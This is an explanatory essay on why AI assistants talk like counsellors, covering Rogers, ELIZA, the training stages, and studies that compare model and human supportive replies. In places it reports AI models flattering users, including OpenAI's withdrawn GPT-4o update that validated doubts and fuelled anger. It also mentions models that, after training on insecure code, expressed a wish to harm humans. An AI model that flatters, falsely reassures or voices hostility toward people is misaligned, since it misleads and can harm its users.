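# How AI assistants came to talk like therapists, and whether their developers meant it

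## What therapeutic speech is, and how an assistant learns to talk

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often write like counsellors. They restate what the user said, describe the user's feelings as understandable and offer reassurance, sometimes to people who only wanted a fact. Therapeutic speech means wording typical of counselling, whoever uses it and in any setting. Companies build assistants in several stages, and any stage can introduce a habit of speech, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it.

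Someone might ask an assistant why their bread came out dense. A plain answer would be that the dough probably did not rise for long enough, and that the next batch should sit until it has doubled in size. The answer below gives the same diagnosis in a counsellor's manner, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence in the answer | What a counsellor would call it |
|---|---|
| "It sounds like you put a lot of care into this loaf and hoped for more." | Paraphrasing, or reflection: restating what a person said to show understanding |
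| "It makes sense that you feel let down." | Validation: telling a person that their feelings or reactions are understandable or normal |
| "Nearly everyone who bakes has pulled a brick out of the oven." | Normalising |
| "You haven't done anything wrong." | Reassurance |
| "What were you hoping this loaf would be like?" | An open question |
| "The dough probably needed longer to rise." | Advice, and the only part the baker asked for |

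The baker mentioned neither care nor disappointment, so the opening responds to feelings the assistant assumed. The reassurance is also false, because the baker made the loaf dense by cutting the rise short. Affirming a user when the facts call for correction is sycophancy, which overlaps with therapeutic speech but is not the same thing. The remark about bricks in the oven is quite possibly true and isn't flattering, but it is out of place.

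Spillover is therapeutic speech in answers to users who showed no distress and asked for no support. The bread answer is an example. If the baker had written that a bakery had fired them that morning over the loaf, much the same sentences would have been a reasonable reply. Identifying spillover therefore requires reading the user's message as well as the answer.

### Where the phrases come from

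Much of this vocabulary comes from the American psychologist Carl Rogers and his client-centred therapy, in which the client leads and the therapist mostly tries to understand. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) held that a counsellor best conveys understanding by a "sensitive reflection and clarification of the client's attitudes". For him, acceptance involved neither approval nor disapproval. He also wanted counsellors to avoid questioning, advice, persuasion and reassurance, among other things. The bread answer breaks these rules at least three times. An assistant that reflects, reassures and then advises is therefore not strictly Rogerian.

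Rogers came to dislike how people understood the method. In a later essay, *Empathic*, he recalled that a social worker had probably given him the idea of "reflecting" feelings back to clients, and that the word eventually made him cringe. Others had reduced his approach to repeating the client's last words. He meant something closer to guessing at a feeling and checking the guess with the client. In one of his examples, a group leader suggests to a man that he might be angry at his father. The man doesn't think so. The leader asks if he might be dissatisfied, and he half agrees. When the leader suggests he is disappointed, the man agrees and begins to talk. An assistant that guesses at a feeling in the first line and gives its whole answer in the same message skips the checking.

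William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit. It turned Rogers's attitude into skills that a trainee can practise. SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, teaches these skills under the acronym OARS: open questions, affirmations, reflective listening and summaries. Its *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) includes a sample interview with a man whose wife thinks he drinks too much. The counsellor restates the wife's worries, asks what worries him, tells him that it takes courage to talk to a stranger about something frightening, and finally sums up and asks whether anything is missing.

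SAMHSA advises counsellors to offer two or three reflections for each question they ask. Affirmations should begin with "you" and point to something specific the client did ("You took a big step in coming here today"), and counsellors should not confuse them with praise. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, while a complex one offers a guess about what the client meant, which the counsellor must be ready to drop. Reflection lets a counsellor be supportive without agreeing with the client. Counsellors also use it to steer the client toward change, by picking out and repeating the client's own statements in favour of it. Someone who asks an assistant why a loaf of bread came out dense gives it no such statements to reflect.

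A computer program was imitating this style by 1966. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, searched each typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", the program replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". The keywords and rules were in a separate script, and the only serious scripts at the time made the program respond roughly as a Rogerian therapist would.

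Weizenbaum chose that manner because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption, which the speaker makes unaided, maintains the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". ELIZA's therapeutic speech was therefore designed throughout. The program performed best with users who were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum could also point to the rule behind every reply, whereas present-day assistants have no such table of rules.

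A counselling phrase in an assistant's answer doesn't prove that the developer trained it on counselling transcripts, because such phrases have long been common outside therapy. A psychology textbook from Macmillan advises general readers to paraphrase, invite clarification and reflect feelings in their own relationships. Rogers quoted with approval a 1970s-style "Rap Manual" that taught ordinary people to say back what another person had said. The phrases fill self-help books and advice columns, and friends use them with each other. Developers also collect text from many places. *Do you talk to AI when you're feeling down?* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Neil, 2025) lists academic papers, e-books, blogs, YouTube transcripts and Reddit comments among the usual sources, and a phrase like "That sounds really hard" could have come from nearly any of them.

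### How a phrase can get in, stage by stage

In pretraining, a developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who has to model many characters. To continue a story about two colleagues after the same job, the model must track what each of them wants, and to continue a forum thread, it must imitate how the people there write. If people on forums answer sad posts with sympathy, the model learns to predict sympathy after a sad post. A developer can already get a crude assistant out of a base model by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and a helper, which the model continues with whatever helpers in its training text tend to say.

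Post-training, the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant, commonly begins with examples to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them as ideal responses from people or existing models. The new model can learn phrases directly from these examples. If the person writing them likes to begin with "Great question, and a really common worry", the model picks that up. It may also learn a way of speaking indirectly. In the view of Marks and colleagues, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, including that character's other traits. They point to experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm humans. By the same logic, examples that show patience but use none of a counsellor's vocabulary could still lead the model to adopt that vocabulary.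 This is an extrapolation, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

**Preference data and the reward model.** Next, raters compare answers and choose the one they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data, and a second model, the reward model, learns from them to score new answers. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that raters' own biases enter at this stage, because validation feels good to the rater whether or not it helps anyone in the long run. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

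Even a mild preference among raters can affect a reward model's scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one opens with "That sounds frustrating", and they choose that one 60% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the answer with the phrase about 0.4 higher.

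In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If that penalty has a typical form and a strength of 0.1, and training reaches its optimum, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 58. A phrase that used to open one answer in a hundred would then open more than a third of them. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but it pushes in the same direction. The raters in this example liked the phrase only slightly, and nobody wanted it in a third of all answers.

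Companies combine several scores at this stage. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The weight given to each score matters as much as the choice of scores. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

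**Constitutions and judge rubrics.** A constitution is a developer's written statement of the character and conduct it wants from a model; OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, says Claude uses the company's constitution to generate training conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses. Developers can also write a judge rubric, a list of criteria that one language model uses to grade another's answers. These texts mostly name qualities and leave the wording open. Given a rubric line such as "shows care for the user", the grading model has to determine which wording counts as care. If it gives the point to "I hear you" and withholds it from a quick, correct answer about bread, the phrase spreads even though no human wrote it down.

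**Synthetic data** is training text that a model wrote. It can appear in any of the stages above, and it can pass habits from one model to the next. If an older assistant reassures too often, the examples it writes will too. Filtering helps if someone knows which phrases to look for.

The **system prompt** comes last. It is text that a developer places before a conversation to instruct the finished model, without changing the model's parameters. A line such as "be warm and supportive" can produce therapeutic speech immediately, and deleting the line tests whether it was responsible. The system prompt is also the quickest thing to change. OpenAI edited it late on a Sunday night to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy, while restoring the old model took about another day.

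### Three answers to "was it intended?"

Suppose an assistant keeps writing "it makes sense that you feel this way". Its developer may have intended this, but there are also two ways it could be unintended.

A *specified trait* is one that the developer wrote down as a goal before training for it. For example, a company might write in its guidelines that the assistant should acknowledge a user's feelings before giving advice. It then writes training examples that follow this guideline, and the finished model does the same.

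A *side effect* is a trait nobody asked for that results from training towards a specified goal. For example, a company might want its model to be patient with beginning programmers. If the best-rated examples of patience also happen to contain a lot of comfort, the model could start telling experienced engineers that they are not falling behind.

*Unspecified drift* is a change in style between releases that follows from no stated goal. In one version of an imaginary assistant, two answers in a hundred contain "be gentle with yourself", and in the next version ten do. The company changed its mix of training data and several other things in between, and none of its aims had anything to do with gentleness. (Persona drift is something else: an assistant moving away from its default character within a single conversation.)

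Telling a side effect from drift requires knowledge of the training, so an investigation can change how a habit is classified. OpenAI has published an unusually clear example of a habit that looked like drift but turned out to be a side effect, though it involved the word "goblin" rather than therapeutic speech. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and at first the company had no explanation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the rise to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. The reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

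Outsiders could not have run that audit. "Makes sense" is also harder to track than "goblin" because it appears far more often in ordinary answers. The same question arises about the reassuring phrases of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could be a side effect or drift.

### Intended here, unintended there

The goblins also show that whether a developer intended a behaviour can depend on the setting. OpenAI wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful. It did not ask for playfulness in other conversations, and it applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the habit was strongest where OpenAI had trained for playfulness. But as creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI points out that reinforcement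 learning does not guarantee that a behaviour stays in the condition that produced it. Some of the model's outputs were then added to the examples used for imitation, and GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, used the words more than its predecessor had.

The same thing could happen with comfort instead of playfulness. A developer might sensibly write that the assistant should console people in grief, and train it on conversations with the bereaved. Saying "It makes sense that you feel this way" is a specified trait in those conversations. If the training also makes the sentence more likely in answers about baking bread, that is a side effect. The developer's document would be good evidence that it intended the assistant to say this to grieving people, but hardly any evidence that it intended the same for people asking about bread.

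The user can change the setting too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports on nearly 9,000 answers from GPT-5.6 to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered in its default manner, as a friend or as a therapist, and the study sorted its supportive behaviour into soothing, reframing and endorsing. The mix changed with the role. The model endorsed users mainly by agreeing with their reading of events and their moral judgments, not by using more emotional language, so an answer can take the user's side in a fairly flat tone. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) uses a finer scheme of ten tactics. Because every post in the GPT-5.6 study came from someone who wanted advice or a hearing, the study shows how the model gives support but not whether that style spills over into other conversations. When an assistant talks like a therapist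 because the user asked it to, it is doing what the user requested, even if the developer never planned for it.

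## How model replies differ from human replies

People also restate, validate and reassure when they comfort each other in writing. To find out whether assistants have a distinct style, researchers collect replies from models and people and count the techniques each uses. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* does this phrase by phrase for 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people. All of them answer posts by Reddit users looking for support.

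The first of its two studies used 101 posts about romance, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. The researchers hired 27 people with a degree in psychology or a related field, who wrote 290 replies. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 answered every post, which made 303 more. The instructions were not quite the same. The people were to write as a close friend would, at any length. The models were to act as "a peer supporter" and to write something "appropriate and empathic" in 100 to 150 words. (GPT-4 Turbo overshot the limit and averaged 234 words, the same as the people.)

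Three raters then worked out a list of ten tactics and marked where each one occurred. The examples below are invented replies to a tenant whose flatmate moved out overnight.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You came home to an empty flat and a rent bill you can't pay alone." |
| Validation (V) | Affirms or normalises the feelings, or reassures | "Anyone would be shaken by that." |
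| Emotional expression (X) | Gives a reaction of their own | "I'm so sorry." |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises or encourages | "You will get through this." |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "Now you can choose who you live with." |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Ask your landlord for two more weeks." |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or resources | "Landlords often agree if a tenant asks early." |
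| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience | "My flatmate did the same to me." |
| Questioning | Asks to hear more | "Did she leave a forwarding address?" |
| Assistance | Offers to help in person | "You can stay with me this weekend." |

Therapeutic speech falls mostly under paraphrasing and validation, since the researchers count normalising and reassurance as validation.

The second study was larger and less controlled. It used 1,000 posts and newer models from the same three families (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3). For the human replies, the researchers took the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post. Because there were nearly 4,000 replies to mark, they used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to mark them. They first tested it on the replies from study 1, where its marks agreed moderately well with the human ones, with an average F1 score of 0.70 (1 is perfect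 agreement). Its score for validation was only 0.59, so the validation rates from study 2 are less certain.

### Which tactics the models use

The percentages here are the share of replies that contain a tactic at least once.

| Model | Paraphrasing | Validation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 100% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 100% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (study 1) | 97.0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
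| GPT-4o (study 2) | 99.3% | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 99.8% | 89.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 3 (study 2) | 95.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% |

The models used mostly the same tactics in each reply, while the hired writers, who had psychology degrees, varied theirs. Both used between five and six different tactics per reply. Paraphrasing alone doesn't distinguish the models from the writers, who paraphrased in 91.0% of their replies and gave advice in 88.6%.

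Some tactics hardly appear in the models' replies. In study 1, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen 2.5 in 0.9%. None of the three disclosed an experience of its own, while the hired writers did so in 17.2% of their replies and the Reddit commenters in 68.2%. The researchers suspect that the models' lack of self-disclosure is a design choice, because a model that described a personal experience would be making it up.

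The validation rates sound more extreme than they are, because the researchers' coding guide counts a reply as validating if it contains a single phrase such as "That's hard" or "You're not alone". A reply that opens with "That's hard" and then gives ten lines of practical advice scores the same as one that validates throughout. The models, the posts and the annotator all changed between the two studies, and any of these changes could have lowered the figure for advice.

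### A template for comfort

The more striking result concerns the order of the tactics. The researchers wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per tactic, and counted neighbouring repeats once. They then looked for a pattern that fits as many replies as possible, using a regular expression, which is a formula for describing sequences of characters. The opening of their template looks like this:

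`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". A reply fits the opening if it may start with an expression of feeling, then has any mixture of paraphrasing and validation, may add sympathy or encouragement, and then moves to advice, information or more paraphrasing. The full template continues with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, which alternates warmer passages with practical ones. A reply matches if it begins with the whole sequence, or if it follows the sequence but ends early, after the opening or any later block.

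Six of the example sentences above make a short reply to the tenant:

"I'm so sorry. You came home to an empty flat and a rent bill you can't pay alone. Anyone would be shaken by that. Ask your landlord for two more weeks. Landlords often agree if a tenant asks early. You will get through this."

Tagged by hand, this reply becomes XPVAIE. `X?` matches the apology, and `[PV]+` matches the next two sentences. `[XE]?` matches nothing, because the next letter is A. `[AIP]+` then matches the advice and the fact about landlords, so the opening covers five of the six letters. `[VXER]+` matches the encouragement at the end. The reply matches the whole pattern because it ends at the end of a block.

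A different reply might go: "My flatmate did the same to me. Did she leave a forwarding address? Ask your landlord for two more weeks." This reply fails to match the template at the first letter because it opens with self-disclosure, which the template doesn't include. The template also leaves out questions and offers of help.

| Who wrote the replies | Match the opening | Match the template | Tactics covered in matching replies |
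|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers (study 1) | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (study 1) | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters (study 2) | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o (study 2) | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3 (study 2) | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

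The template fits 83 to 90% of the models' replies in study 1, compared with 40% of the human replies. In study 2, it fits 60 to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones. Study 2 is the fairer test because the researchers developed the template on study 1 and left it unchanged, and the result there is still strong.

It is easy to read too much into the 6% for Reddit. More than two thirds of those commenters told a story of their own, and a reply that opens with one can't match the template. The template also describes how models write, and a search over Reddit comments alone might find a pattern that is common in people's replies but not in models'. For the hired writers, the researchers threw out replies with obvious signs of AI use but could not rule out that some AI-written replies remained. Removing those would probably lower the 40%.

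The two groups of people differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the models. The hired writers favoured the tactics in nearly the same order as the models did, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, while the correlation between the hired writers and the Reddit commenters was only 0.37. The hired writers had psychology degrees and were paid to write the most empathic reply they could, and it is hard to say how much each of these contributed to a style fairly close to the models'. The models do not sound like the average popular Reddit comment, which matters for what pretraining can explain.

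**Successive models of one family** resemble each other closely. The tactic rates of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o correlate at 0.88, those of the two Llama models at 0.89, and those of the two Qwen models at 0.85. The researchers conclude that differences in training seem to have had no effect on the template the models learn. The Qwen results fit that conclusion poorly. Qwen 2.5 matched the template more often than any other model in study 1, and Qwen 3 matched it least often in study 2. Qwen's match rate fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 14 for GPT and 2 for Llama. The posts and annotator changed between the studies for all three families, so those changes can't easily explain all of Qwen's fall. The model itself probably changed too, perhaps only in how densely it used tactics. Qwen 3 used about 12 tactics in 120 words, while Qwen 2.5 used 11 in 166.

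### Compared with therapists

Early models gave advice much sooner than a good counsellor would. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as therapists and sorted their replies into 13 kinds of behaviour. They compared these with 259 motivational interviewing conversations that other researchers had already labelled as high or low quality. GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist. It asked about the client's experiences 14.2 points less often and about the client's emotions 9.5 points less often. Offering more solutions and asking fewer of these questions are both typical of the low-quality sessions.

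All four models also reflected more than the average therapist, which is typical of good sessions. They reflected clients' needs and strengths much more than even the good therapists did. Most of the models also normalised more than average, telling clients that everyone feels this way. Counsellors commonly say this, but in these conversations the weaker therapists said it more.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) used a more controlled set-up. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and the companion app Replika, answered the same two scripts, in which the client's messages stayed the same regardless of the replies. One client had relationship trouble. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later mentioned suicidal thoughts. Over both scripts,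 the average therapist asked for more detail 6.6 times and the average chatbot 3.4 times. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0 for the therapists), affirmed more (2.3 against 0.8) and reassured more (1.6 against 0.2).

But the chatbots also wrote far more, averaging about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. Per word, they made fewer suggestions than the therapists and affirmed slightly less. They still reassured about twice as much per word, though that ratio is rough because the seventeen therapists gave only three or four reassurances in total. A user who reads the whole answer, however, sees every suggestion in it.

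The same tendency appears when a model has to continue a real session. In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write the therapist's next turn at 3,706 points in 154 recorded sessions, given the conversation so far. Its turns were much longer than the therapists' and not very similar to them (0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical). Where the two differed most, the therapist tended to clarify something, ask a direct question or end the session, while the model expressed sympathy and reflected first. The prompt had explained reflection and affirmation and told the model to use them, so the study is weak evidence of what the model would do by default, but it does suggest that the model had trouble identifying when to stop using them.

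Not every study has found a clear difference between human and model replies. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) compared therapists' written answers on a counselling website with the replies of a small robot running GPT-3.5, and found them close in meaning on similar themes. But the method turns each text into numbers that mostly reflect its topic. "Have you talked to her?" and "You should talk to her" would probably score as similar, although a counselling teacher would praise the question and correct the advice. Even a perfect match would not show that the model had learned from therapists.

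### Compared with peers

Models differ from ordinary people on mental-health forums in other ways. For *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) took 24,114 posts from 55 such forums on Reddit, along with 138,758 replies from members, and had models answer the same posts. Most of their figures are for GPT-4 Turbo. Its replies scored 19% higher on an automatic measure of empathy than the members' replies and contained 62% more emotional support. They used "I", "me" and similar words 70% less and angry words 90% less, and they contained almost no swearing. A reader would need about eleven years of schooling to follow the model's replies and about seven to follow the members', according to a standard readability formula.

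The model's replies were also much more alike than the members' replies, scoring 57% lower on a measure of how far each reply lies from the average one. The researchers also read 50 posts and their answers, and found that the model usually acknowledged the person's difficulties and then listed suggestions, often the same ones, such as seeing a professional or joining a support group. That resembles the template, although this team used different methods and did not tag tactics. Members asked follow-up questions and told their own stories. When some posters asked specifically to hear from people who had been through the same thing, the model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

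### Newer models and the missing questions

Until recently, the evidence was that models often reflected what users said and affirmed them, as counsellors do, but asked few open questions. All three are among the four skills that trainees in motivational interviewing learn.

In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in three models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Working with clinical psychologists, they defined ten therapist "moves", and a classifier labelled every turn with one or more of them. The human sessions came from a licensed archive of cognitive and behavioural therapy. As in the study by Teferra and colleagues, the models wrote the next turn at each point of a real session. They also ran whole sessions with another model playing the client.

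| Share of turns with this move | Clinicians | Models continuing a human session | Models running their own session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting, validating or normalising | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Explaining how something works | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The clinicians made about two reflections for every question, the ratio that US guidance on motivational interviewing recommends. When the models continued a human session, they asked more than three questions for every reflection.

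The instructions in this study nearly forbade the therapeutic manner, so the results don't show that newer models have dropped it. Each turn could have at most two sentences and do only one thing: ask, reflect or propose a focus. The prompt also allowed questions with no preamble and instructed the models to "sound like a real person, not a therapist performing empathy". A model following these rules could not paraphrase, validate and advise in one turn. The scoring may also widen the gap, because the classifier counted a bare "okay" as a sign of shared understanding, and therapists say "okay" often when talking aloud.

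The study does show that models readily ask questions when the prompt favours it. Chiu and colleagues had already seen this with GPT-4. One revised prompt raised its questions about experiences from 29.9% to 57.0%, and another cut its normalising from 21.9% to 10.5%. GPT-3.5 also asked more when told to, but its normalising barely changed. At least for GPT-4, the stronger model, the mixture of comfort and advice was a default that a few words in the prompt could shift.

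The lack of skill-building was harder to correct. When a human therapist had already started an exercise, such as a role-play, the models continued it about as often as the clinicians did. When the models led the session, they almost never started one. Baldo and colleagues also tried giving the models the ten moves as tools, so that a model had to choose a move before writing. This brought the balance of questions and reflections much closer to the clinicians', but skill-building stayed at 2% or less in the sessions the models led.

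### Readers rate the models higher

People like these replies, whatever their faults as counselling. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 500 people rated the replies from study 1 for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The hired writers' replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The paper also cites two reviews. In one, all 19 measured effects favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. People rate a reply as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it, so the advantage shrinks when readers learn the source.

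In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), 13 therapists and ChatGPT responded to short scenes from couple therapy. The 830 participants could rarely tell which responses were ChatGPT's, and they generally rated those responses higher on key principles of psychotherapy. The language of the therapists' and ChatGPT's responses differed measurably, and the researchers think ChatGPT's more positive tone may explain part of the preference.

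These ratings don't establish that people like the template itself, because the models' replies differ from the human ones in tone and polish as well as in the order of their tactics. The raters in the template study were also judging replies to someone else's post. A stranger may favour a reply to the abandoned tenant that neatly acknowledges each point, while the tenant might have preferred one from a person who said it had happened to them too.

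### All of these people wanted support

The template study's 96% for validation comes from a model that was told to be empathic and given only posts that asked for support. The other comparisons are limited in the same way, because their models acted as therapists, answered clients in distress or replied on mental-health forums. Like the study of GPT-5.6, these comparisons do not measure spillover.

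The sameness of assistants' replies is not just a product of researchers' prompts. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited 24 people who used assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least weekly, and collected 75 of their chats. They describe the assistants' language as homogeneous, and as consistently personalised, positive and persuasive. But these users, too, had come for support, and the study did not compare the assistants' replies with human ones.

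Researchers could measure spillover by looking for the ten tactics in answers about bread, tax forms or broken code. Paraphrasing would be a poor measure, because the coding guide counts any restatement of what a person said, even a practical one such as "You said the dough only rose for an hour." Validation would be a better measure, because a question about flour expresses no feelings to validate.

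## What base models already contain

The replies compared so far all came from finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training produced the style. Some of it may come from pretraining. The text a base model learns from includes the words of therapists, priests, estate agents and friends. When the model has to continue a text by somebody helpful, it may already be likely to write like a therapist. A developer who wanted only a helpful assistant would then also get some therapeutic speech.

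Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this idea in *The Assistant Axis*, though they did not count phrases. They mapped the characters a model can play, located the default assistant among them, and then checked what that location corresponds to in a base model.

### Finding the assistant among 275 roles

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, which researchers call activations. Averaging each activation over an answer gives a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Answers written in a similar character tend to lie near each other.

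Lu and colleagues used the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester, counsellor and ghost, and five prompts telling the model to play each one. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, including "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers used a grading model to remove answers that were out of role, then averaged the activations of the rest at a middle layer. This produced one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only in part.

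They then ran a principal component analysis. The first component, the direction along which the points are most spread out, was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other. The researchers also had the models answer the questions as themselves, and these default answers lay only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end.

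The assistant axis is a simpler version of the same direction:

`axis = average of default answers − average of role vectors`

In a toy model with only two activations, the default answers might average (6, 2) and the roles (2, 2). The axis would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number would matter. In what researchers call steering, adding a small multiple of (4, 0) to the activations while the model writes would push it towards the assistant, and subtracting it would push it away.

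### Steering a base model

Lu and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis taken from the assistant-trained versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings to continue. Three were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two were about character ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). The researchers collected 400 continuations for each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

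Steering towards the assistant made continuations about purpose describe supportive and professional jobs more often, including therapist and consultant. Religious purposes became much rarer in both models. Continuations about character mentioned traits like friendliness, kindness and helpfulness more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that it gains associations such as being an AI later.

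So a base model connects something about the assistant with therapists. But the test measured what the speaker claimed to do for a living, not how the speaker talked. "My job is to help people recover from trauma" would count as a mental-health purpose, although it contains no validation or paraphrasing. The category was also broad, covering therapists, social workers and hypnotherapists. Both base models date from 2024, so the web text they were trained on may already have included some chatbot answers.

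### Where the axis came from

The bigger problem is that the axis came from models that had already been post-trained. If post-training had made the assistant warm, the axis would contain that warmth, and adding it to a base model would bring out warm characters such as therapists. The experiment would give the same result even if the base model would have produced a brisk character, such as a librarian, without the axis.

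Lu and colleagues fed the role-played answers, which the assistant-trained version of Gemma had written, to the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components closely matched those of the assistant-trained version, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means identical. The base model therefore already distinguished these characters in much the same way, but the check doesn't show which characters it would have written itself.

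However, base Gemma produced more professional jobs and fewer mental-health ones when the researchers steered it with the first principal component, computed from the roles alone, instead of the axis. The two directions are similar, but only the axis uses the default assistant's own answers. Some of the therapist-like manner may therefore come from whatever sets the default assistant apart from an ordinary consultant, and post-training could have added that. This result comes from only one model, and the comparison in Llama 3.1 was ambiguous because the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others.

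A model playing a role also keeps much of the assistant, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds by breaking activations down into smaller features. In Llama 3.1 8B, features tied to the assistant were active 74% of the time in default answers and 56% of the time in role-play, but were absent when the model wrote characters in a story. A "counsellor" vector taken from role-play therefore partly represents the assistant pretending to be a counsellor. The findings may also be specific to English and other widely written languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a separately built assistant direction matched the axis for the same language at 0.77 in languages with plenty of training text, but only at 0.60 in those with little.

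### The default assistant is not especially a counsellor

If the default assistant were mostly a therapist, the counsellor role should be among the roles closest to it. Lu and colleagues list the five closest roles and traits for each model.

| Model | Closest roles | Closest traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
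| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

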